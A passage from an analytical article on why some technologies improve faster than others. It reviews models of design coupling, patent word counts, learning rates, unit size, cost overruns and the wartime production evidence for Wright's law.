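Suppose the maker puts a standard interface around C, such as a fixed plug and voltage, so that changing C no longer affects A or B. C's coupling falls to 1 and B becomes the bottleneck, with d* = 2. With γ at 1, a tenfold cost cut now takes 100 times as many trials instead of 1,000. Protecting only A from changes in C would also have lowered d* to 2, since C's coupling would then be 2. Separating B from A first would have left d* at 3, because C's coupling would still be 3.

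Adding a link can even lower d*. If changing A also affected C in the original design, A's coupling would rise to 2, but the maker could then get a cheaper C by redesigning A without disturbing B. This would reduce d* from 3 to 2. Measuring complexity by the average number of links would miss this improvement, because that average would rise.

### Steady progress and jumps

The number of bottlenecks determines how smoothly a technology improves. If several components are equally slow to improve, each contributes a similar share of the cost, so an improvement in one lowers the total only modestly. If one component improves much more slowly than the rest, it eventually accounts for nearly all the cost. The total then barely changes until a trial on that component succeeds, then falls sharply.

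McNerney and colleagues compared seven-component designs, simulating each one 50,000 times. In one design, four components tied as the slowest, each with a best route of 2, and costs fell steadily. In another, the slowest component had a best route of 4 and the next slowest had 2, and costs fell in irregular steps. After each large drop, the second-slowest component made up more of the cost for a while, so costs fell faster until the slowest component dominated again.

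Luck matters more in the second design. Two runs that start from the same design can have very different costs after the same number of trials, depending on when the rare successes occur. If a real technology has a single bottleneck, several flat years are therefore weak evidence that progress has ended. Similarly, a line fitted to a short series that includes a jump would overstate the pace of improvement.

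### From trials to years

A model of trials gives an experience curve. To get the generalized Moore's law, trials must also grow exponentially with time, which Basnet and Magee attribute to the way inventors combine ideas.

In Basnet and Magee's model, all technologies draw on a shared pool of operating ideas, or ways of using a natural effect. For example, light can travel down a glass fibre by reflecting repeatedly off its inner surface, and engineers have used that idea in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting. Inventors pair existing ideas, and some pairs produce a new idea that joins the pool. If each idea is paired once per time step and each pairing succeeds with probability P, the pool grows by a factor of 1 + P/2 each step. With P at 0.25, the logarithmic growth rate is ln(1.125), or 0.118 per step.

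Growth cannot continue forever if the pool starts with a few basic ideas and inventors can use each only once in any combination. Ten basic ideas allow 1,023 combinations. In Basnet and Magee's model, science therefore supplies new basic ideas, and new instruments from technology help science advance. When they started with five basic ideas and made new ones rare, the pool grew in bursts, at an average of 0.039 to 0.055 per step. With more basic ideas or a faster supply, growth stayed close to 0.118 for most of the runs.

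If each idea in the pool gives every technology one trial, the number of trials grows as exp(Kt), where K is the pool's growth rate. The number of ideas that a technology successfully absorbs then grows as exp(Kt/d), according to McNerney and colleagues' result with γ set to 1. A technology with higher coupling d therefore still absorbs ideas exponentially, but at a slower rate.

Basnet and Magee add one more cause of different rates. An absorbed idea lets engineers change some design variable, often a size, and physics determines how much performance changes as a result. The speed of a transistor is roughly inversely proportional to its width, and the number that fit in a given volume rises as its width falls. They estimate that computations per second per cubic centimetre vary as s^(−3), where s is the width, so making transistors 10% narrower raises performance by 37%. A blast furnace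 has to get bigger to improve. Its capacity grows with its volume, s³, and its cost with its surface area, s², so capacity per dollar grows only as s. Engines gain even less from size once they are large. Writing A for the size of this exponent, they arrive at

K_J = A_J × K / d_J

where K_J is the logarithmic improvement rate of technology domain J and d_J is its coupling. With K at 0.10, a technology with A = 3 and d = 1 would improve at a logarithmic rate of 0.30, or 35% a year. One with A = 1 and d = 3 would have a rate of 0.033, or 3.4% a year.

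Measured rates differ by a factor of about 22 between the slowest and fastest domains. Basnet and Magee suggest that A could vary by a factor of three or four and d from 1 to about 6, which would together give a range of 18 to 24. This agreement offers limited support because the upper limit of 6 is only their judgement of what seems reasonable. They also note that chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines. If A differed threefold, coupling would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.3, which is plausible, but they did not independently measure either technology's coupling. Their later paper *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* tests the relationship between coupling and measured rates.

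The equation also depends on Basnet and Magee's strong assumption that a 1% increase in absorbed ideas changes the relevant design variable by 1%, whatever the technology. If furnaces and transistors had equal coupling, furnaces would have to grow by the same percentage each year as transistors shrink. Physics doesn't require this, and a furnace owner may have no use for a larger furnace. If the assumption is wrong, two technologies with the same A and d could still improve at different rates.

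Their d_J also differs from McNerney and colleagues' d*. It is the coupling of a typical component, which would be 2 for the original three-component design, while d* is 3. The difference is small when components are similarly coupled but could be large for a design with a single bad bottleneck.

Exponential improvement depends on growing effort. The number of pairings rises with the size of the pool, so inventors must make more attempts every year. Basnet and Magee cite the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and engineering graduates as evidence that effort has grown. If effort stopped growing, the equation would no longer predict a constant percentage improvement.

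### Why engines are harder to decouple than chips

*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) argues that physics prevents engineers from using clean interfaces to avoid the coupling that may slow improvement in machines that carry a lot of power. Whitney was responding to research sponsors who had urged mechanical engineers to copy the methods of chip design, in which engineers test a small set of standard elements and then combine millions of them.

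Whitney estimated that about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts and bring it to production in three years (900 person-years), while an aeroplane with as many parts might need 5,000 people for five years (25,000 person-years).

A chip's elements pass information to one another while drawing almost no power from each other, so each behaves nearly the same in a large circuit as it does alone. An engineer who has tested an element once can therefore use it anywhere. By contrast, a propeller's load changes how its turbine runs, and engineers must match the two to transfer power efficiently. Whitney says that isolating them as well as chip elements would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

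Low power also makes errors easier to contain. A five-volt chip can treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a zero, so the next element removes small disturbances. In a machine, vibration, heat and wear spread from part to part, and these side effects sometimes carry as much power as the main function. A jet engine's rotor needs balancing to within about 0.01%, or it may destroy the engine. Mechanical engineers often spend more time preventing such side effects than making the machine do its job.

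Mechanical engineers also deliberately give one part several functions. The case of a car's automatic transmission carries loads, holds fluid, muffles noise and keeps the gears in position. Using a separate part for each function would make each easier to change, but the transmission would be bigger and heavier. Standard interfaces can also add size and weight. The pins on an electronic connector are already much larger than their currents require, so manufacturers can standardise them with little penalty, but a standard joint for a high-power machine may add too much weight.

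Whitney compares design effort and doesn't measure coupling or improvement rates, but his comparison does give a physical reason to expect a lower d for information technologies than for engines and motors. It also suggests that some machines can avoid the higher d if electronics take over their function. Digital electronics could replace mechanical calculators because a calculator's job is to process information, and its moving parts were only a means of doing that. Electronics can't replace an engine in this way because an engine's job is to supply power.

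Chips are only partly separable. Whitney warns that packing elements closely can cause heat problems, which designers must check for across the whole chip. Industry engineers also told him that making chips was harder than designing them. A new manufacturing process could keep hundreds of people working on problems of materials, chemistry, optics and heat. A chip might therefore have low coupling in its circuit design but high coupling in its manufacturing process. The relevant d* then depends on whether design or manufacturing limits improvement in the metric.

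### Limits of the models

Engineers use their knowledge to choose changes rather than picking them at random. If that knowledge lets them discard nine bad ideas out of ten before testing, they need fewer trials, but α stays the same as long as the advantage doesn't change as the technology improves. A more serious problem is that each trial in McNerney and colleagues' model draws a new cost regardless of the current design, whereas engineers usually modify what they have. If a trial instead multiplied the current cost by a random factor, the chance of success would not fall as the cost fell, and costs would decline exponentially with trials instead of following a power law. Coupling could still slow progress, but the formula α = 1/(γd) would no longer hold.

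The value of d* also depends on how finely someone divides the design. If an engineer treats A and B in the original three-component design as a single unit, C affects two components instead of three, so d* falls from 3 to 2 although the product hasn't changed. In principle, a higher γ for the combined unit offsets the lower d*, because lowering the sum of two costs is harder than lowering one. But McNerney and colleagues have no independent way to measure γ. An AI system could likewise be divided into hardware, algorithms, data and evaluation, or into thousands of separate pieces.

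Trancik, who helped develop the model, told MIT News that it was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as two kinds of solar cell. Their γ should be similar, and an engineer can divide both designs into components in the same way. Comparing a solar cell with a power station would require much more confidence in the chosen γ values and in how each design was divided.

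The model holds the matrix fixed, but engineers sometimes replace the whole design. Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, compare a propeller engine whose patent drawings label 196 parts with an early jet engine that has about 50. The jet produced 2,187 horsepower, compared with the propeller engine's 600, and later engineers could build on its simpler design. Part counts don't measure coupling, but the example shows how a technology that passes through several designs could improve faster than the d* of any one of them would suggest. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation who was not involved in McNerney and colleagues' work, told MIT News that research budgets should pay for simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones.

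Simplifying a design can limit how good the product could become. McNerney and colleagues leave this out, because coupling never makes a design better in their model. Benzell and Brynjolfsson include it in a separate model of how firms put new ideas into practice. Adding elements raises the best quality a product could reach, but also adds points at which it can fail, and the product is only as good as its worst point. If a watch has 10 elements, and each must be adjusted individually and against every other, it has 10 + 45 = 55 such points. Splitting it into two modules of five, and adjusting the modules against each other once, reduces the number to 31. Adding elements is worthwhile only if it raises the best possible quality by a larger percentage than the number of points of failure. A highly coupled engine may therefore be the right design even if it is slow to improve.

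α describes progress per trial, but nobody counts trials directly. McNerney and colleagues list cumulative production, investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as possible substitutes, each of which could give a different α for the same technology. Sahal's relation, with trials in place of production, gives the yearly rate of improvement. With γ at 1, a technology with a d* of 4 whose total trials double every year improves by 19% a year, while one with a d* of 1 whose total trials grow by 10% a year improves by 10%. A complex technology can therefore improve faster than a simple one if its makers increase their trials fast enough.

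## Testing whether simpler, more modular technologies improve faster

In Basnet and Magee's equation, doubling a technology's coupling halves its logarithmic improvement rate, if nothing else changes. Testing this requires measuring the coupling of many technologies whose improvement rates are known. A design structure matrix would be the natural choice, but making one for a jet engine means interviewing engineers from every part of the project, and for a thirty-year-old design it may be impossible. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee report that they looked for published matrices and found only one for a technology with a known rate. Researchers have therefore relied on substitutes such as the wording of patents, expert judgement and the size of the product. Results for or against the theory may therefore be due to the substitute.

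### Counting words in patents

Inventors often describe in a patent what was wrong with earlier designs. One wrote that the liquid in a capacitor could leak and damage nearby electronics, so the maker had to seal the case. Basnet and Magee treated such passages as signs of coupling and looked for words that reliably accompany them.

Two researchers read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar panels and CT scanners, spread evenly over the decades since the 1970s. They marked descriptions of conflicts between two functions, effects of one component on another, and side effects such as heat or corrosion. From these they drew 30 candidate words and counted them in 430 more patents. Most were too rare to be useful, and some, like "corrosion", applied to only a few technologies.

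The researchers dropped two of the eight remaining words. They dropped "problem" because only 58% of its uses in the 60 patents referred to an interaction. Engineers also use it for a new task that a device might perform, such as screening luggage. They dropped "parasitic" because it never appeared in the patents of 12 domains. The final six words were "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Depending on the word, 72% to 98% of uses referred to an interaction.

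Basnet and Magee then counted these words in the title, abstract, background and summary of the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 domains, and divided the count by the total number of words. They left out genome sequencing because long chemical formulas distorted the count.

Domains with fewer of the six words per 100,000 improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word frequency is 0.56, with a p-value of 0.002. If there were no relationship, a correlation this strong would appear in about two of every thousand samples. The correlation accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates (0.56 squared). With only 27 domains, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.77, so that share could be anywhere from about 5% to 60%.

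Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random groups of 14 domains and got correlations between 0.41 and 0.81, so no single domain produces the result. But this check can't detect a fault in the word counts, because every group uses the same ones.

The word counts are probably inaccurate for some technologies. Aircraft have the highest frequency of the six words, as the theory suggests, but MRI and CT scanners have some of the lowest, even though Basnet and Magee name MRI machines, along with jet engines and aircraft, as examples of complex products. Both scanners improve quickly, at 61% and 44% a year, so if their counts are too low, the true correlation is weaker than 0.56. Electrical telecommunications, by contrast, has one of the five highest frequencies, although Whitney's argument about low power suggests that a technology that carries information should have little coupling.

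The words may partly measure how people write patents. Inventors in an old mechanical field have more earlier devices to criticise than those in a young field. If young fields also improve faster, the correlation would appear even if coupling had no effect. The 72% to 98% figures don't settle this, because they come from only five technologies and don't show how many interactions the inventors described using different words.

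Basnet and Magee attribute part of the scatter to physical scaling, which is in their equation but not in their test. This is reasonable, because a correct theory with two causes would give only a moderate correlation for either one. Matrices for even ten of the 27 domains would be more informative than more word counts, because they would show whether counts of the six words correlate with coupling at all.

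### Complexity and customization

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon energy technologies and asked which features distinguish technologies with high rates from those with low rates. A learning rate, which they call an experience rate, is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. It equals 100% minus the progress ratio, so a progress ratio of 80% is a learning rate of 20%. An improvement rate depends on both the learning rate and how fast production grows.

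Malhotra and Schmidt sort technologies into a three-by-three grid by design complexity and need for customization. Roberts interviewed them about it in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an episode of the energy podcast Volts. To judge complexity, Schmidt asks how many other components have to change when an engineer upgrades one, and whether the engineer knows how to change them. This is close to the definition of coupling. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without further changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart.

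Customization is the redesign a technology needs for each place or user. A solar panel looks the same in India and Switzerland, while a rooftop solar system needs some adaptation to the roof. Insulation for existing buildings and biomass plants, whose design depends on what they burn, need the most customization.

| Design complexity | Standardised | Mass-customised | Customised |
|---|---|---|---|
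| Simple | Type 1: solar panels, LEDs | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| Design-intensive | Type 2 | Type 2: wind turbines | Type 3 |
| Complex | Type 3 | Type 3 | Type 3: nuclear plants, biomass plants with carbon capture |

Type 1 technologies should have the highest learning rates and Type 3 the lowest. Schmidt told Roberts that solar panels have a learning rate of 20% to 25%. Schmidt thinks people can use the grid to tell whether a new technology's rate is likely to be 10% or 12% rather than 20% or 25%, but not to tell 12% from 15%.

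Nuclear power's learning rate is worse than any of those figures. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used five decades of US data and found that later plants cost more than the first of their kind, which makes the learning rate negative. Malhotra pointed out that France and South Korea reduced costs somewhat through centralised programmes that kept building. Each country also has its own safety rules and approval standards, so some of a nuclear plant's customization comes from regulators rather than the design.

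Long gaps between attempts also slow the improvement of Type 3 technologies. An engineer who improves a nuclear plant's design can't find out whether the improvement works until the next plant is built, possibly by another country. Technologies can also change type. Early wind turbines came in many local designs, but manufacturers later settled on common platforms and now adapt details such as blade coatings to the climate.

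The grid's weakness is that Malhotra and Schmidt placed the technologies by judgement, already knowing that solar panels had become cheap and nuclear plants had not. That knowledge could have made solar panels seem simpler. Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and call for a systematic, replicable way to place technologies. They told Roberts they were trying to measure complexity using the text of patents. They had only a tentative idea for customization, which was to measure how much the designs on the market vary.

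Schmidt also described unpublished work that complicates the idea that simpler technologies improve faster. A solar panel has few parts, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and most of the innovation has come from improving those steps, for example by slicing silicon into thinner wafers. A stone axe is simple both to design and to make, and nobody expects its cost to fall sharply. Some complexity in manufacturing may therefore help, because it gives engineers more to improve. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the number of components doesn't affect the long-run slope, but better options never run out in the model, and they might for a real product with five production steps.

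*Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) uses the typology to forecast the cost of direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. It divides each design into components and gives each component the learning rates of mature technologies with similar complexity and customization needs. Schmidt complained to Roberts that most earlier forecasts had borrowed the learning rate of solar panels, although a capture plant will never be a small mass-produced product.

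Once the world can capture a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a liquid-solvent design would cost $341 per tonne by the central estimate, with a 90% interval of $226 to $544. The interval for a calcium oxide design is $230 to $835. The researchers tested their method against past data before applying it, a check that Malhotra and Schmidt's original grid lacked. The intervals are still wide, and they don't account for the possibility that a component was misclassified.

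### Unit size

Unit size is much easier to measure than coupling or customization. A solar panel produces a few hundred watts, and a large reactor produces about a billion. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared the learning rates of energy technologies with their unit size in megawatts, on a logarithmic scale. Smaller technologies tended to have higher learning rates (R² = 0.33, p = 0.0007). This correlation is about as strong as the one Basnet and Magee found using their word count.

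The usual learning rate for energy technologies measures the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative capacity. Capacity can grow through more units or bigger ones, so this rate combines the effects of both. Wilson and colleagues therefore calculated a "descaled" rate, which removes the savings from bigger units and measures the remaining fall in cost per doubling of the number of units.

Suppose manufacturers quadruple the number of turbines ever built while the average turbine becomes four times as large. Cumulative capacity rises sixteenfold, or four doublings. If the cost per kilowatt halves, the conventional learning rate is 16%, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. Now suppose that the increase in size alone would have cut the cost to 66% of its starting value. Experience then accounts only for the fall from 66% to 50%, which is a factor of 0.76. The number of turbines doubled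 twice, and 0.87 squared is about 0.76, so the descaled rate is 13%.

Smaller technologies also had higher descaled learning rates, again with an R² of 0.33, but the p-value rose to 0.025. These p-values imply that the first comparison covered about 31 technologies and the second about 15. Both include nuclear power and flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station smoke, and both technologies have strongly negative learning rates. In a sample of 15, two such points can substantially change the slope of the fitted line.

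A learning rate measures improvement per doubling of cumulative production, so it already allows for the extra practice that makers of small units get. Going from 100 reactors to 200 is one doubling, as is going from 100 million panels to 200 million. If every unit counted as one trial, unit size would have no effect on the exponent in McNerney and colleagues' model. To learn faster, small products must have some other advantage, such as lower coupling, less customization or quicker feedback from each attempt.

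Unit size may predict learning mainly because small things tend to be simple. Among products that consumers and businesses use, such as appliances and vehicles, Wilson and colleagues found that cheaper units have far fewer parts, with an R² of 0.77. Their charts relate only two variables at a time, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of complexity. A good test would compare products of similar complexity but very different size.

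Wilson and colleagues also found that technologies with cheaper units take less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, though the R² is only 0.22. Cars are an exception. They are fairly small but spread slowly because they needed new roads and changed how people lived. Faster adoption can lead to improvement by increasing production, but the two are not the same.

Technologies with large units can also become cheaper by making those units larger. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger plants account for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of US coal power between 1908 and 1970. Solar manufacturers got a comparable benefit from bigger factories, which account for more than a third of the fall in panel costs between 2001 and 2012. How much further the cost of a technology with large units can fall therefore depends partly on how much bigger the units can still get.

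### Different rates within one product

Solar panels and reactors have different buyers, regulators and histories. Many of those differences disappear when researchers compare parts of the same product. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) compares the hardware in a solar installation, such as panels and inverters, with its "soft technology". The term covers installation techniques, permitting practices and ways of managing supply chains, according to *New paper on hardware and soft drivers of solar energy cost trends*, a summary from Klemun's research group, the Deployment Lab.

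A solar installation now costs about 1% of what it did in 1980. HKUST's *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition* reports that soft technology accounts for only 10% to 15% of that fall, and hardware for the rest.

Better hardware can reduce soft costs, such as installers' wages, even when soft technology stays the same. If panels become more efficient, for instance, a crew has fewer to mount for the same power. Klemun and colleagues modelled these links by relating each cost to the features that affect it. Hardware improvements lowered both hardware and soft costs, whereas improvements in soft technology lowered only soft costs.

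Here a link between components was useful, as in the three-component design where an extra link gave the bottleneck a second way to improve. Counting such a link as harmful coupling would lead to the wrong forecast for soft costs.

Soft technology also spread less readily between countries. Manufacturers sell the same panel worldwide, but a quicker permit procedure in one town may not help the next. Differences between countries therefore persisted, and soft costs became a larger share of the total, as a slow component does in the bottleneck model. This is probably the best evidence that customization slows improvement, because hardware and soft technology are used in the same installations, so demand for both grew together. However, hardware may have received more research funding, and the comparison covers only one technology.

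Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, applied a similar division to water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The core of the machine, called the stack, is mass-produced, but most of the cost is in supporting equipment and in engineering, procurement and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assumed, rather than measured, a learning rate of 20% for stacks and 10% for everything else, based partly on experience with solar power, and calculated the consequences.

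With these rates, the costs that fall more slowly become a growing share of the total. If the stack starts at 40% of the total and every part goes through the same number of doublings, the whole plant begins with a learning rate of 14%. The rate falls to about 12% after ten doublings and continues towards 10%. A forecast based on a single learning rate fitted to the early years would therefore predict too large a fall in cost.

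Atouife and Jenkins also showed that the spending needed to cut costs depends heavily on what counts as one technology. The two main kinds of stack are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). The world has about 24 gigawatts of stacks, of which only about 1 gigawatt is PEM. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost of a PEM stack takes just over three doublings of production. If PEM costs fall only with PEM production, about 9 gigawatts and $3 billion of spending are enough. If they fall with the combined production of both kinds, the doublings start from 24 gigawatts and cost $60 billion.

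Sharing experience makes progress more expensive here because the learning rate is held fixed while the starting point changes. The two kinds differ in their materials and manufacturing, which is a reason to count their experience separately, although some knowledge surely passes between them. A similar choice arises between countries. For costs other than the stack, Atouife and Jenkins estimate that the United States would reach $1,000 per kilowatt after installing 54 gigawatts itself, if experience stays within its borders. If experience spreads freely, the world as a whole would have to install 189 gigawatts. The study assumes that modular parts have higher learning rates, so it doesn't test that claim. It does show that a forecaster can get the learning rate right and still be wrong about the necessary spending by a factor of twenty.

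### Cost overruns and modular projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, studied a different outcome, the cost overruns of 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They compared each project's inflation-adjusted final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. They theorize that projects made from "modular natives", building blocks that were modular from the start, such as solar cells, carry less risk than projects made to order.

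| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share with an overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed the first four types as "modular natives" and the other 19 as "other". The mean overrun was 12% for the modular natives and 54% for the others. The chance of an overrun also fell faster with its size among the modular natives. For projects that went over budget, the researchers fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a given ratio of actual to estimated cost falls as a power of that ratio. The power was 2.63 for the modular natives and 0.97 for the others, so doubling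 the ratio divides the chance of exceeding it by about six for the modular natives but only by about two for the others. Because the power for the others is below 1, their theoretical average is infinite, and the average of past projects is a poor guide to the next one.

The classification makes this a weak test. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the project types by overrun, noticed that those at the top looked modular, and then labelled the top four as modular natives. Any group chosen from the top of a ranking will do better than the rest, and a small p-value doesn't correct for that. Their division between pipelines and roads is especially doubtful, because the two have almost the same overruns and pipelines make up 71% of the "native" projects. IT projects make up about half of the other group, and without them the group's mean overrun falls from 54% to about 33%.

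They had hoped to score each project type for modularity and correlate the scores with overruns, but they know of no generally accepted way to measure modularity. They ask other researchers to repeat the test on other data. Having independent raters score the 23 types without seeing the overruns would already be an improvement.

Even a sound version of this test would measure predictability, not improvement. An overrun is the amount by which a project exceeds its own estimate, so a technology that costs the same every year has no overrun if its builders expect that cost. Roads come in close to budget, but that doesn't show that they are getting cheaper. IT projects go far over budget, although the computers they use have improved faster than almost anything else. Good estimates may help a technology improve by making investors more willing to pay for the next unit, but that effect needs separate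 evidence.

Wilson and colleagues compared 350 electricity projects and found that overruns tended to grow with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, but to shrink for wind and solar. A large solar farm repeats the same small unit many times, so the size of the unit may matter more to the risk of overruns than the size of the project.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues connect modularity to learning, but the figures in their solar panel example are inconsistent. They report a learning rate of 20%, production doubling about every three years, and a 90% fall in cost over a decade. Ten years at that pace is 3.3 doublings, which would cut the cost by only 52%, whereas a 90% fall would take about ten doublings.

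### A checklist for judging a technology

The table compares solar panels and nuclear plants on five questions. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that each feature affects the speed of improvement.

| Feature | Question | Solar panels | Nuclear plants | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | If one part changes, how many others must change? | Few | Many | Moderate for the direction of the effect, weak for its size |
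| Unit size | How large is the smallest complete copy? | Hundreds of watts | About a billion watts | Moderate as a predictor, weak as a cause |
| Customization | How much redesign does each place or user need? | Almost none | A lot, partly because safety rules differ | Moderate, though nobody has a standard measure |
| Cost and speed of a trial | What does it take to try a change and see the result? | A change to a production line | Often a new plant | Weak, mostly theory and case histories |
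| Physical scaling | Does a larger or smaller version perform better per unit of resource? | Little gain from a larger panel | Larger plants can cost less per watt | Good within some technologies, weak across them |

Trials get a low grade, even though every model of the process depends on them, because none of these studies measured how long trials take or what they cost across a range of technologies. Anyone with access to a company's engineers can get better evidence by asking how many changes they tested last year, what each one cost and how many they kept.

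Physical scaling has the opposite problem. Wilson and colleagues report savings from larger units in coal, gas, nuclear, wind and bioethanol, even after allowing for learning. But nobody has shown that differences in scaling explain why one technology improves faster than another, which is its role in Basnet and Magee's equation. Physical scaling is also the only row in which nuclear plants have the advantage, yet their costs rose.

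The five answers are not independent, so an assessor shouldn't simply add them up. Small products, for example, tend to have few parts and are usually quick to test. A product that is small but highly coupled, or large but standardised, deserves more thought than one on which all the answers agree. Finding a mature technology with the same unusual combination can help, because its measured rate of improvement gives the assessor a starting point.

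The questions work better on parts than on whole products. In a solar installation, the panel and the building permit get opposite answers on customization, so a single answer would hide the part likely to slow the installation's improvement. An assessor should also write down the answers before looking at the technology's cost history, or have someone who doesn't know that history answer the questions.

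## Separating design from spending, production and borrowed ideas

Solar panels have a design that is easy to improve, but governments have also subsidised solar power, and factories have made panels in rapidly growing numbers. Any of these could help explain how fast panels have improved. Basnet and Magee's word counts and Wilson and colleagues' unit sizes both correlate with faster improvement, but neither comparison adjusts for effort, so some of the progress attributed to design in each may have come from spending.

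Adding a time trend to Wright's law makes the problem easier to see:

c = c₀ · y^(−α) · exp(−at)

Here y is cumulative production, as before, and a is the logarithmic rate at which cost would fall if production stopped. If cumulative production grows at a logarithmic rate g, cost falls at

k = a + αg

Sahal's relation, k = αg, is the special case with no time trend. In McNerney and colleagues' model, coupling affects α, while g depends on how fast makers expand production. The trend, a, covers improvement that doesn't depend on production, such as gains from laboratory research and ideas from other industries. A high k therefore doesn't by itself show that a technology's design makes it easy to improve.

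### Why steady growth hides the cause

Suppose a product's cost falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year while its cumulative production grows at 0.25. Three different explanations fit these rates equally well, and their predictions would differ only if production growth changed.

| Explanation | a | α | k at g = 0.25 | k at g = 0.50 | k at g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
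| Half of each | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Production only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

More years of data don't help if production keeps growing at the same pace. Year-to-year swings in production help less than one might expect, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths them out.

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned against building learning curves into economic models for this kind of reason. The effect of lower prices on sales adds to the problem. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out Nordhaus's model in a simple form. Demand grows at a rate d by itself, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. If everything grows steadily, an analyst who fits Wright's law without a time trend will get

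apparent α = (a + αd) / (d + aε)

Suppose makers learn nothing from production, so the true α is 0, but outside advances cut the cost at a rate of 0.04 a year. Demand grows at 0.05 by itself, and because ε is 1, the falling cost adds another 0.04, so production grows at 0.09. The apparent α is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, which looks like a strong learning rate of 26%. A government that paid to double production would expect the cost to fall by 26% as a result, but the cost would keep falling at 0.04 a year, just as it would have without the spending.

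When production grows smoothly, a regression that includes a time trend can't reliably separate the effect of production from the trend. Lafond and colleagues report that in Nordhaus's data, including the trend changed some estimates of α by more than a factor of ten and often gave implausible values.

### Production in the Second World War

To separate the two causes, researchers need a case where production changed unevenly and for reasons unrelated to cost. American arms production in the Second World War comes close to meeting both conditions. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces bought what they needed for the war with much less regard for price than ordinary customers have. Production later levelled off and fell.

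Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, four months after production began, and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car continued to fall. This suggests that the monthly rate of output was not the main cause of the fall in labour per car. Accumulated experience and the passage of time both remain possible causes.

Lafond and colleagues combined data on many products in three datasets. They modeled the change in the logarithm of cost as a constant plus a multiple of the change in the logarithm of cumulative production. The constant is the time trend, the change in log cost that would occur if cumulative production did not grow. Dividing it by the average change in log cost gives the share of the cost decline attributed to the time trend.

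| Measure of cost | Series | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Time trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit of munitions | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and the time trend mattered about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Half is a fair summary of the trend's share, but it varies from a third to three fifths between datasets, and some of the estimates are fragile.

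The contract prices are the weakest evidence. With the trend included, the effect of experience isn't statistically significant, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. The researchers also had to estimate how many units makers had produced before the war. Other plausible estimates would raise the trend's share to as much as 70%.

Factories also bought machinery during the war, which can reduce labour hours even if no one learns from production. An early study of Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, attributed their falling labour requirements to experience. Lafond and colleagues report that Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that the early study had greatly overstated the effect of learning. The same problem may affect their own labour figures, for which they estimate the largest effect of experience.

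The study also lacked monthly data on research spending for each product. Military research grew quickly during the war, so both the experience estimate and the trend may include its effects. But much of that research went into making weapons better rather than cheaper, which would limit its effect on cost. Most factories also made large numbers of a fixed design, so the results may not apply to products that manufacturers keep redesigning.

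Even so, this is better evidence that production lowers costs than any number of smooth experience curves. Two equally good designs can improve at different rates because one has a faster-growing market. The effect of experience also varied widely between products. Lafond and colleagues mention design complexity as one possible reason but did not measure it.

### Improvement before commercial production

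Some technologies improve before anyone sells them. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved substantially before there was any commercial production. Researchers improved them by creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller.

These 13 cases show that technologies can improve rapidly without commercial production, but not how much production contributes once it begins. They also can't show how often laboratory work succeeds, because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved.

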